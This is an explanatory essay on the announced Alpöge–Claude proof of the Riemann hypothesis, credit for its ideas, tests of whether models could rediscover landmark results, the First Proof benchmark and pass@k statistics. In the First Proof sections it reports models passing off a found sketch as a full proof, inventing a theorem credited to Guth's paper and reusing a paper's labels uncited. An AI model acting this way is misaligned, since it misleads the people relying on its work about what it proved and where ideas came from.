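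According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the problem as active. Before awarding the prize, the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

### How the argument works

An illustrated guide to the code, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate concerns sums like this one:

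G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a prime p or a power of p, and 0 otherwise. The other two terms subtract the sum's expected size. For y = 10, only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute, and the sum is 9.1145. Subtracting 23.0259 and adding 15.7722 leaves 1.8608.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046 × √y of log 2π, which is 1.8379. When y is 10, that limit is roughly 0.15. A zero with real part 0.9 would eventually break the limit, because it would make G(y) swing by amounts that grow like y^0.9.

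The hard estimate shows that suitable combinations of such sums never rise much above √x on certain long stretches of numbers, which can start as far out as one likes. Limiting only the upward swings is enough to rule out zeros to the right of the critical line, because any such zero would eventually make those swings too large. Zeros off the line come in mirror pairs, so there are none on the left either.

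Alpöge describes the estimate as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov was counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system, such as the remainders 0 to 6 after division by 7. He constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times at x = 2, where its multiplicity is three. Counting multiplicity, a polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, so if one of degree 1,000 is zero ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. A high multiplicity makes this limit sharp.

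A polynomial's derivative is zero wherever the polynomial has a multiple zero, but whole numbers do not have derivatives, so multiplicity has no obvious meaning for the ordinary primes. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that the proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift stands in for one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested that for a sum over the primes up to X the chain should have about √X lifts, or roughly a thousand for the primes up to a million. Of the many things Claude did, Alpöge picked this suggestion as the one that would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

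Alpöge also asks what else the length could have been. In textbook versions of Stepanov's argument, the multiplicity is about the square root of the size of the number system, so a specialist might have guessed √X by analogy. It may have been harder to see that theta lifts could stand in for multiplicity. Alpöge says this idea came out of the joint work, but he does not say which of them thought of it first.

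### Who did what

The earliest idea on Alpöge's timeline came from OpenAI's model, whose proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist was published by OpenAI on 6 October. Alpöge recognised the argument as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. Later that month he had a new and very simple proof of a celebrated theorem about finite number systems, though it is unclear how much Claude contributed to it. He thought that two ideas from this simpler setting could work together for the ordinary primes, and he guided Claude towards a situation where they might. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. The timeline ends on 16 November, so the work took about six weeks.

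| Part of the work | Who did it, according to Alpöge | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge, who had hoped since his student days to work on it | None, but nobody disputes it |
| Choosing the route | Mostly Alpöge, starting from the OpenAI argument | OpenAI's paper is public |
| Key ideas | Both, with Claude suggesting the length of the chain and many later steps | The code contains the ideas but not their origin |
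| Detailed proof | Mostly Claude, partly in areas Alpöge had not mastered | The amount of mathematics written in six weeks |
| Formalization in Lean | Both, in unstated proportions | The code is public |

Alpöge is credible in one respect, because he is giving away much of the credit for a problem he says has been sacred to him since childhood. But he works for the company that sells Claude, and he announced the proof a day after the company went public. He rejects the cynical explanation for the timing.

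A more serious weakness is that Claude compiled the timeline. Alpöge warns that for the parts where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a summary that he calls "slop" and that might make no sense. Those parts matter most for judging whether the ideas came from a machine, and much of the evidence about them comes from Claude.

The code is only a little help in working out who supplied the ideas. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of all the modules, links steps on the timeline to where they seem to occur in the code, and marks each match as clear, plausible or weak. A clear match shows that an idea is in the proof, but not who proposed it. Alpöge did not release the prompts, the transcripts or a count of failed approaches.

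Anthropic documented its August result on the critical line much better than the full proof. The paper (Claude 2026) names Claude as the source of the argument and its verification, credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and describes the discovery in an appendix. Sumner, who is not a mathematician, got only a partial result, while Alpöge, a number theorist, got the full proof. This comparison can't show how much Alpöge's guidance added, because he could also build on OpenAI's October argument and may have had a stronger version of Claude.

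### What readers have learned since

Alpöge expected others to find much shorter arguments. Within a week, on 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted the shorter proof, including the two official Lean kernels that were still checking the long version when Maier wrote. There is also a more readable edition of 300,000 lines.

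Explanations written for people are less complete than the Lean proof. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements that it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dated 2 December, gives a shorter derivation but also omits the proof of the crucial arithmetic bound. Mathematicians can therefore now explain how the hypothesis follows from the hard estimate, but the complete proof of the estimate exists only in Lean. This is also where Claude's reported contributions are concentrated.

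Many mathematicians are interested in the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it. A readable argument, when one exists, also spreads quickly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that experts had worked through OpenAI's theorem on zeta zeros less than two weeks after its release.

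### A draft written without AI

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026) posted a second claimed proof, Alessandro Maria Masullo's draft on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and described it in *Hurried Announcement* as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist, had been studying the draft for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before anyone announced it.

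The draft has 940 pages and took about twelve years, according to *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Masullo started it as a graduate student under Conrad. About eight hours after it went online, mathematicians reading it with AI models reported problems. One important calculation may be wrong, and another deduction does not hold. The part that should reach the final conclusion contains only placeholder text and does not state or prove the central theorem.

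Masullo says he has finished the mathematics but not the writing. He had expected to spend about a year revising the draft, which he knew contained many errors and considered unfit to circulate. Conrad has said that a major revision is under way. As of late November, the draft was unfinished and was not a proof, though a respected specialist takes its author seriously.

If the revised version works, it will show that a person could reach the result without AI, though in twelve years rather than six weeks. Mathematicians would also have two proofs of the same theorem, one of them made without machine suggestions, which would make it much easier to tell which ideas the problem required.

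### What people had predicted

Very few people expected a proof in 2026. In August Scientific American described the problem as "no closer to being solved", even after Claude's work on the critical line. Mowshowitz records that in July users of the forecasting site Metaculus still expected a proof in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. He adds that many forecasters seldom update their numbers, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than those dates. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it gave 0.05%.

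In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls Terence Tao saying in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. On a podcast in October, Tao said that the hypothesis was still beyond AI and that people and machines together might make further progress around 2050. According to Alpöge's timeline, work on the proof had already begun by the time of the podcast.

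Tao was clearly wrong about how soon someone would find a proof, but his March remark about what the problem required may turn out to be right. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Using theta lifts in place of Stepanov's multiplicity could still be the new connection Tao had in mind.

### What each view can claim

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most impressive example yet for people who think that AI has caught up with mathematicians. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans. He compares it to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake. One objection to AI's earlier successes is that companies may have picked the problems afterwards because they suited a machine.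 That objection doesn't apply here, because people had named this problem in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

However, a strong specialist and Claude solved the problem together. This is good evidence that such a pair can do what no specialist had done alone, and fairly good evidence that Claude can do very difficult mathematics in areas its partner has not mastered. It does not show that Claude would have chosen this approach by itself.

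Zador draws the opposite lesson and compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. He used file names and other text to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, effectively 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%. This fits a system that succeeds through wide knowledge.

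Zador warns that he is not a mathematician, and sorting steps in this way is unreliable. A classifier trained for a similar purpose for the interactive map agreed with a language model's reading of a module only about half the time. More importantly, a wide range of fields in the finished proof doesn't show how many dead ends came before it, because somebody who saw the right connection at once could have written the same proof. The proof's original length is not good evidence of brute force either, since 76,000 lines are now enough.

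The release illustrated almost perfectly the concern of people who value understanding above theorems, since even its author could not explain the argument from beginning to end. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof, and that it must give them insight. By this definition, Alpöge and Claude had not yet proved anything on 20 November, whatever the checkers accepted. This is an unusual use of the word, and it has the awkward consequence that the same argument will become a proof if somebody finishes a clear account next year, although its correctness will not have changed. Their point about insight is stronger, but it may not apply for long, because Rubinstein, Holtz and others are already extracting the ideas.

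A readable account of the hard estimate would let specialists compare its main step with earlier attempts and see whether it has a precedent. In February, Connes (2026) surveyed 165 years of these attempts in *The Riemann Hypothesis*. The long chain of theta lifts might also turn out to be unnecessary. Holtz's version still uses repeated lifts, but if a later version does not, the suggestion that most amazed Alpöge was not essential to the proof, and the credit belongs to whoever had the simpler underlying idea.

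To show who had that idea, Anthropic or Alpöge would have to publish the full transcripts, including the failed approaches and his exact hints. Even a clear written proof would not show this. A few words from an expert at the right moment, or an unprompted suggestion from a model, can matter more than thousands of pages of calculation. Researchers could then repeat the work with a version of Claude trained before 20 November, giving it OpenAI's October papers but none of Alpöge's hints.

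## Could a model have found a landmark result from what was known before it?

Repeating the work on the Riemann hypothesis with an older version of Claude would be a knowledge-cutoff test, because the proof would not be in that version's training data. Such a test is fairly easy to arrange for a proof two weeks old, but much harder for the great results of earlier centuries, because every current model's training data describes them many times.

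Asked to prove that the real numbers outnumber the whole numbers, a current model will give Georg Cantor's 1891 argument, which is in many textbooks. Researchers call the presence of such solutions in training data contamination. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it combines known results in ways that can amount to real research. It can be hard to tell where a given solution lies. They concede that their benchmark, Epoch AI's set of 68 Erdős problems, does not address contamination.

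*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a current model to act as if its knowledge stopped earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later years, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly linked to the question. A model playing a mathematician of 1873 might avoid Cantor's name and still describe numbers in terms of sets, a habit that spread largely through Cantor's work.

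### Hassabis's test and a mathematical version

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system able to do this would be artificial general intelligence. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes him making a similar point earlier, when he asked whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented the game.

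The choice of year matters because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity bends light, so the model would start with the question and part of the answer. Physics is useful for this test because the theory makes numerical predictions. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun should deflect passing starlight by about 0.83 seconds of arc, and general relativity gives roughly twice that. A model that derived the larger figure from a new theory could not have copied it from Einstein's 1911 paper.

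Cantor's discovery would make a good mathematical counterpart. Suppose someone claims to have a numbered list of every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, which begins like this:

```
1:  0 1 1 0 ...
2:  1 1 0 0 ...
3:  0 0 0 1 ...
4:  1 0 1 1 ...
```

The diagonal from the top left is 0, 1, 0, 1. Changing every digit on it gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. This new sequence differs from the first sequence in the first digit, from the second in the second digit, and from every other sequence somewhere, so it is not on the list. The same method produces a missing sequence for any list, and a small adjustment extends the argument to the real numbers.

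Cantor raised the question for real numbers in a letter to Richard Dedekind in November 1873, and had already proved the result by another method in a paper of 1874. A test of whether a model could discover the result should therefore train it only on text from October 1873 or earlier. The training text would include the mathematical books, journals and letters of the time in German, French, Latin, Italian and English, along with enough ordinary writing for the model to learn the languages. It should come from the original printings, because later editors add notes.

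Choosing the prompt is harder. "Prove that the real numbers cannot be listed" reveals the answer. One could instead use Cantor's own question, "Can one pair the real numbers with the whole numbers so that none is left over?", but asking it was a large part of the discovery. Dedekind could not answer it and did not think it worth much effort, and Cantor wrote back agreeing that it was not. One could leave the question out by asking the model to continue the research on trigonometric series that had led Cantor to think about infinite sets of points.

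If the prompt contains the question, success should mean a correct proof, since guessing "no" would be right half the time. If the prompt leaves the question out, the model would also have to recognise it as a good one. If the model listed ten thousand questions and a historian found Cantor's among them, the historian would have made the choice, using knowledge of what happened next.

Galois theory would test something else, because the question was already public. Mathematicians wanted to know which polynomial equations can be solved using only arithmetic and roots. Joseph-Louis Lagrange had studied rearrangements of an equation's solutions, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of this kind exists for degree five. Évariste Galois found a criterion for any particular equation, based on a group of rearrangements of its solutions. One could give a model everything known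 up to 1829 and ask it the same question. A correct criterion would be a success, and a concept of a group that also worked for other problems would be a greater one. The answer would need careful grading. In 1831 Siméon Denis Poisson advised the Paris Academy not to approve Galois's memoir because he could not follow the proof. A modern referee could make the opposite mistake and read group theory into a vague remark.

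### Models that have read only old text

Several groups have trained language models from scratch on old writing. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). According to *Time Machine Experiments*, it learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Developers of current models commonly use more than ten trillion. GPT-1914 is far smaller, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and learned from books published between 1880 and 1914. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) estimates that training it on commercial computers would have cost $1,440. The paper describes training from scratch on period writing as the only approach guaranteed to keep out later ideas, but the model writes less fluently and cogently than writers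 of the period.

Later knowledge can still get in by accident. Talkie's developers used conventional software to read scanned pages, because newer AI systems sometimes insert present-day facts into old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff reveal a leak, and correct answers about earlier events suggest that the model knows its period. For the Cantor test, researchers could ask the model what a countable set is.

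These models have mostly interested people who study forecasting and human behaviour, and nobody has announced that one has passed a test like Hassabis's. Talkie, GPT-1914 and the 1913 model can't be used for the Cantor test because their training text is too recent.

If a model of this kind failed, it would be hard to say why. Talkie's training text is in English, but Cantor and Dedekind wrote in German. Current models also owe much of their mathematical skill to reinforcement learning, and a model limited to 1873 would need problems and a way to grade answers that drew only on what was known by then. Lean would be unsuitable for the grading because the modern notions of function and set are built into its language or its library, and the library contains Cantor's theorem.

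The shortage of text does not fully excuse a failure. Somebody who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would get through about 2.6 billion words, roughly 1% of what Talkie was trained on, and Cantor needed less than that. A failure might therefore show that language models need far more text than people do, but not that the discovery was out of reach in 1873. Researchers could learn more from a failure by also testing the model on routine theorems that people proved soon after the cutoff. Failing to prove Cantor's theorem would be informative if the model could prove those, but if it proved none of them, it was probably too weak.

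A cheaper option is to give an existing model theorems that are newer than its training data. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one such benchmark, RealMath, which collects questions from papers posted after a model's cutoff. RealMath needs questions with short answers that a program can mark, so it does not test proofs. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures that mathematicians have stated in their papers. Similar tests instead generate questions from abstracts. But a new theorem is rarely a landmark yet, and its authors may have been giving talks about it for a year before posting the paper.

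### Removing a result and asking for it again

Researchers can also remove specific knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes doing this with a theorem of moderate difficulty. The experimenter would remove the theorem, its paraphrases and the lemmas it depends on, then ask the model for a new proof that a proof assistant accepts.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 20 classic algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to reward answers that were readable but revealed nothing about the algorithm. Afterwards, the models gave away no knowledge of it in 90% to 96% of test answers, on average. The researchers then set programming tasks that required an equally fast method. For Dijkstra's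 algorithm, which finds shortest routes through a network, the prompt asked the model to invent one and stated how fast it had to be. The model could run code, and when it failed, a second copy of it criticised the attempt. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each level of help. These were the average success rates:

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
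| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the models together found only 11 of the 20 algorithms. Most of the other nine are complicated, but Moore's voting method is short. It finds the majority choice in a list of votes by keeping one candidate and one counter, which goes up when the next vote matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. When the counter reaches zero, the next vote becomes the new candidate. The models could write this program when someone explained the steps, so they lacked the idea.

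Criticism from the second copy raised one model's success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, and criticism from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%. But with either kind of criticism or with none, the model found exactly half of the algorithms at least once. The criticism helped it succeed more often but didn't lead it to any new algorithms.

A second experiment left the models' knowledge intact and only prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. Across four models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, the average success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points. The models evidently rely on the name to retrieve the method. They still found 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, compared with 98.8% without the restriction.

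Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates after unlearning as rough upper limits, because traces of the forgotten knowledge may remain. This holds only if unlearning doesn't damage the model's other abilities, and sometimes it did. After Gemma forgot the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in decompressing files, its score on a mathematics contest fell from 82.2% to 45.6%, so its failure to reinvent that algorithm is weak evidence that the undamaged model couldn't. Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies two 2 × 2 tables of numbers with seven multiplications instead of the obvious eight, provides better evidence. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored almost the same on the contest after forgetting it (81.1%, down from 81.3%), yet never found it again without hints. These models are small, and Zhao and colleagues say that the results may not carry over to larger ones.

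A deeper problem with unlearning a landmark result is that the more the result changed mathematics, the more of the subject has to be removed with it. Cantor's diagonal argument is also behind Russell's paradox, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. To make a model forget the argument, one would have to remove much of modern logic as well.

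### First Proof

The First Proof project instead uses research problems whose solutions are not yet public. Its first round, in February 2026, had ten questions from the project's eleven mathematicians. Most were lemmas, smaller results needed for larger papers, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. The mathematicians posted encrypted answers on 5 February and released them on 13 February, so everyone had about a week to try the questions.

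Earlier work mattered even here. The organisers had tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the best public models of the time. In one case, GPT-5.2 Pro found a brief sketch of the answer on the website of Martin Hairer, who had set the question, and presented it as a full proof. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the public models solved only two of the ten questions. The organisers' comments suggest that these were questions 9 and 10, both of which had close precedents. Question 9 extended a theorem that its author had published in 2024. The model's solution to question 10 was better than that of Tamara Kolda, who had set the question, but she then found the model's main idea in a 2016 paper.

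The companies did better with their own systems. OpenAI appeared to have five correct proofs and Google's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Each solved problems that the other missed, and together they solved perhaps eight. Outside teams who combined public models added only one problem to the original two. The proofs were hard to check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two proofs Aletheia gave for question 7, one valid and one with a well-hidden fatal error.

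It was also unclear how much people had helped. In its *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising, asked for more detail after experts read a proof, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this strictly against the rules, although the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules. Google said nobody had intervened in its system's work, but nobody outside the company had run the system.

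*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rules for the second round, in which the organisers ran every system themselves. The systems could use only publicly available models, and had 24 hours and one attempt at ten new problems, with no human input. The problems had proofs of at most eight pages, and several weaker public models had already failed on all of them. Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. To pass, a proof had to be essentially flawless or need only minor revisions. A third round in October was similar, but allowed proofs of up to 12 pages and took marks off for wrong answers.

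| Round | Who ran the systems | Problems solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| February | The participants | Google 6 (one disputed), OpenAI 5, public models 2 |
| June | First Proof | ProofCouncil 6, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro 5, UCLA 5, Momus 1 |
| October | First Proof | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3, Humanize 0 |

ProofCouncil, the UCLA system and Momus are academic programs that call commercial models many times and check the results. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one problem in June because of a technical fault. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, abstained on five of the October problems. Humanize was the only entrant built on a model that anyone can download. First Proof (2026) reports that at least one system solved each of the October problems,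 and that GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36 in total.

The June reports show in unusual detail where the ideas came from. Richard Schwartz had recently proved a long-standing conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be, and he set a related problem that nobody could solve just by quoting the theorem. Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof into the new setting. Two of them reused the labels T, B, D and H from his paper without citing it. For a problem about random sums, the key human idea was a link to an old conjecture about sets of numbers. ProofCouncil reduced the problem to a special case of that conjecture without recognising it, which is surprising if the systems' main strength is their knowledge of the literature. It still proved some cases that appeared to be new. For a third problem, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil took a different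 route from the human proof and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called its proof essentially flawless.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on the conjecture behind their problem, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the problem for $11. Larry Guth's problem had taken about two weeks of part-time work, but no system came close to solving it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made up a theorem almost identical to the one it was supposed to prove and attributed it to one of Guth's papers.

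First Proof is the best available evidence that models can prove new statements without help, but it doesn't test whether they could have made a landmark discovery. Somebody had already chosen each question and stated it in modern terms, knowing that it had a short answer. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

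### What a pass or a failure would mean

If a model trained only on text up to October 1873 were asked Cantor's question and answered it in a few attempts, that would be strong evidence against the view that models succeed only by trying known techniques. Producing the diagonal argument from the mathematics of 1890 would be weaker evidence. Paul du Bois-Reymond had used a similar construction in the 1870s to find a function that outgrows every function on a given list, so a sceptic could say the model had recombined known ideas.

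If the model also came up with the question, that would challenge people who think choosing questions and forming concepts is what makes someone a mathematician, but it would not change the minds of those who value mathematics for the understanding it gives people.

A failure would do little to weaken the claim that AI now matches specialists at proving theorems, because that claim is about models with today's knowledge. It would support the suspicion that these models depend on concepts that took people centuries to develop. But one failed attempt by a model would prove very little, because of all the mathematicians working in 1873, only Cantor is known to have asked this question and answered it. A fair comparison would need thousands of attempts that differed from one another as much as those mathematicians did.

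## What repeated attempts can and cannot find

A machine can easily make thousands of attempts, and a short calculation gives the chance that one of them succeeds. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

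Suppose each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.001 of success. The chance that a thousand attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. An even chance of at least one success takes about 693 attempts, because 0.999^k = 0.5 when k = log 0.5 / log 0.999. A 95% chance takes about 2,995. When p is small, halving it roughly doubles both numbers.

Here, "independent" means that the result of one attempt does not change the chances of the next. A thousand attempts can all use the same idea and still be independent, like rolls of one die. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) found almost no dependence between separate attempts at the same problem, so the formula fits ordinary repeated sampling well. It does not fit the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, because they exchanged messages.

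Researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) generated N attempts, counted the correct ones, and calculated the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contained at least one correct attempt. For example, 10 attempts can form 120 different groups of three. If 2 of the 10 are correct, 56 of those groups contain no correct attempt and the other 64 contain at least one, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%.

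### Long proofs and checked steps

p can be extremely small for long proofs. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9. The whole proof is then right with probability 0.9^100, or about 2.7 in 100,000. The model would need about 26,000 attempts, or 2.6 million steps, to have an even chance of producing at least one correct proof.

If a program checks every step as soon as the model writes it, a mistake wastes only one step. Each step takes 1/0.9 = 1.11 tries on average, so the 100-step proof takes about 111 step attempts. Less frequent checks also greatly reduce the work. Suppose the proof has ten lemmas of ten steps each, and the program checks only finished lemmas. A lemma is right with probability 0.9^10 = 0.35, so it takes about 2.9 attempts on average. The whole proof then takes about 29 lemma attempts, or 287 steps.

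This calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that mistakes are independent and that the checker is always right. Above all, it assumes that one can judge a step without seeing the rest of the proof. Lean can check whether a step follows from earlier ones, but not whether it helps prove the theorem. For example, Euclid's proof works because it uses the prime factors of n! + 1. A model that chose n! + 2 instead could prove that this number is even whenever n is at least 2. Lean would accept that step, even though it doesn't help find a large prime.

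If a tenth of the steps that a checker accepts are dead ends like this one, and the model never goes back, the chance of 100 useful steps in a row is again 0.9^100. This removes the advantage of checking. To keep it, the model must detect when it is making no progress, a skill Gowers calls a nose.

When a proof is in ordinary prose, even the correctness of a step can be hard to judge. *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026), a mathematician's account of using language models in research, describes arguments that slip in an extra hypothesis or apply a theorem where it does not hold. A model can surround one such mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and finding it takes expertise. Idrissi asks two or three other models to look for errors but does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Two checkers that each miss 10% of mistakes will both miss only 1% if their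 misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

### The cost of rarely trying the right strategy

The chance p that an attempt succeeds depends on how often the model tries a strategy that can work and how often it carries that strategy out correctly. Suppose a problem has only one workable strategy. If 0.1% of attempts use it and 10% of those succeed, p is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

| Attempts that use the strategy | Share of those that succeed | Attempts needed for even odds |
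|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | about 6,900 |
| 0.1% | 100% | about 693 |
| 10% | 10% | about 69 |
| none | – | no number is enough |

In this example, using the right strategy a hundred times as often helps far more than carrying it out perfectly.

If the model never tries the strategy, p is 0 and so is pass@k, however large k becomes. A language model usually gives every possible text some probability, so unlimited attempts would eventually produce any proof. But a strategy that succeeds once in a trillion attempts would need about 693 billion attempts for an even chance of success. Brown and colleagues found a case close to a true zero, in which all eight models of the Pythia family failed on every problem in a set from programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each. They suspected that these models had seen too little code in training.

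A model's lack of variety can go unnoticed while its usual strategy works. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of making 24 from the numbers 2, 2, 4 and 6. There are five kinds of solution, including (4 + 2) × (6 − 2) and (6 + 4 + 2) × 2, but all 16 of the model's answers were 6 × 4 + 2 − 2, even though the search method was designed to produce different solutions. The success rate was perfect, but all 16 answers would have failed if the puzzle had forbidden adding and subtracting the same number.

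An experiment with competition problems supports the calculation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, told three fairly weak models which approach to use for each solution. They compared groups of solutions that had the same size and expected quality but covered different numbers of approaches. Groups with more approaches had a higher pass@k for all three models. In a further test, training a model to seek several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives.

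### Coverage rises slowly over many problems

Coverage is the share of a set of problems solved by at least one attempt. It usually rises more slowly than the formula predicts for the average p, and low variety is one reason. Suppose that half of the problems can be solved with the strategy a model uses most often, with p = 0.1, while the other half need one it rarely uses, with p = 0.0001. The average p is about 0.05, so the formula predicts 99.4% coverage after 100 attempts at each problem. But the model will have solved nearly all of the first half and only about 1% of the second, so coverage will be about 50.5%. It reaches 55% after 1,000 attempts and 75% only after about 6,900.

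The average is misleading because a second correct solution to the same problem adds nothing to coverage. A high success rate on easy problems therefore can't make up for a low one on hard problems. Bay and Yearick prove that using the average p in the formula gives an upper limit, which coverage reaches only if every problem has the same p. More attempts also never solve problems with p = 0, so if these make up 20% of the set, coverage can never exceed 80%.

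*Large Language Monkeys* made these curves widely known. With 10,000 attempts per problem, one small Google model's coverage on programming contests rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, a tiny Pythia model went from 0.27% to 57%. Many of its successes may have been lucky guesses, because the test checked only the final answer.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k attempts often followed the rule

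c ≈ exp(−a/k^b)

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to each model and set of problems. Once coverage is high, the unsolved share is roughly a/k^b, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about the same factor. The rule fitted problems stated in Lean less well than the others.

The share of problems left unsolved falls much more slowly than the chance of failing on any single problem, which falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the exponential fall in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and traced the slower overall curve to very hard problems. The model solves the easy problems early, and progress then depends on problems with smaller and smaller values of p. For example, if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts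 and 1% after 99. If every problem had p = 0.5, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after 9 attempts.

The rule therefore depends on how many problems have p close to zero, which a small number of attempts cannot show. After 16 failures, a problem with p = 1/2,000 looks the same as one with p = 0, but 10,000 attempts would almost certainly solve the first and never the second. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by assuming the values of p follow a particular family of curves and making more attempts at the hard problems.

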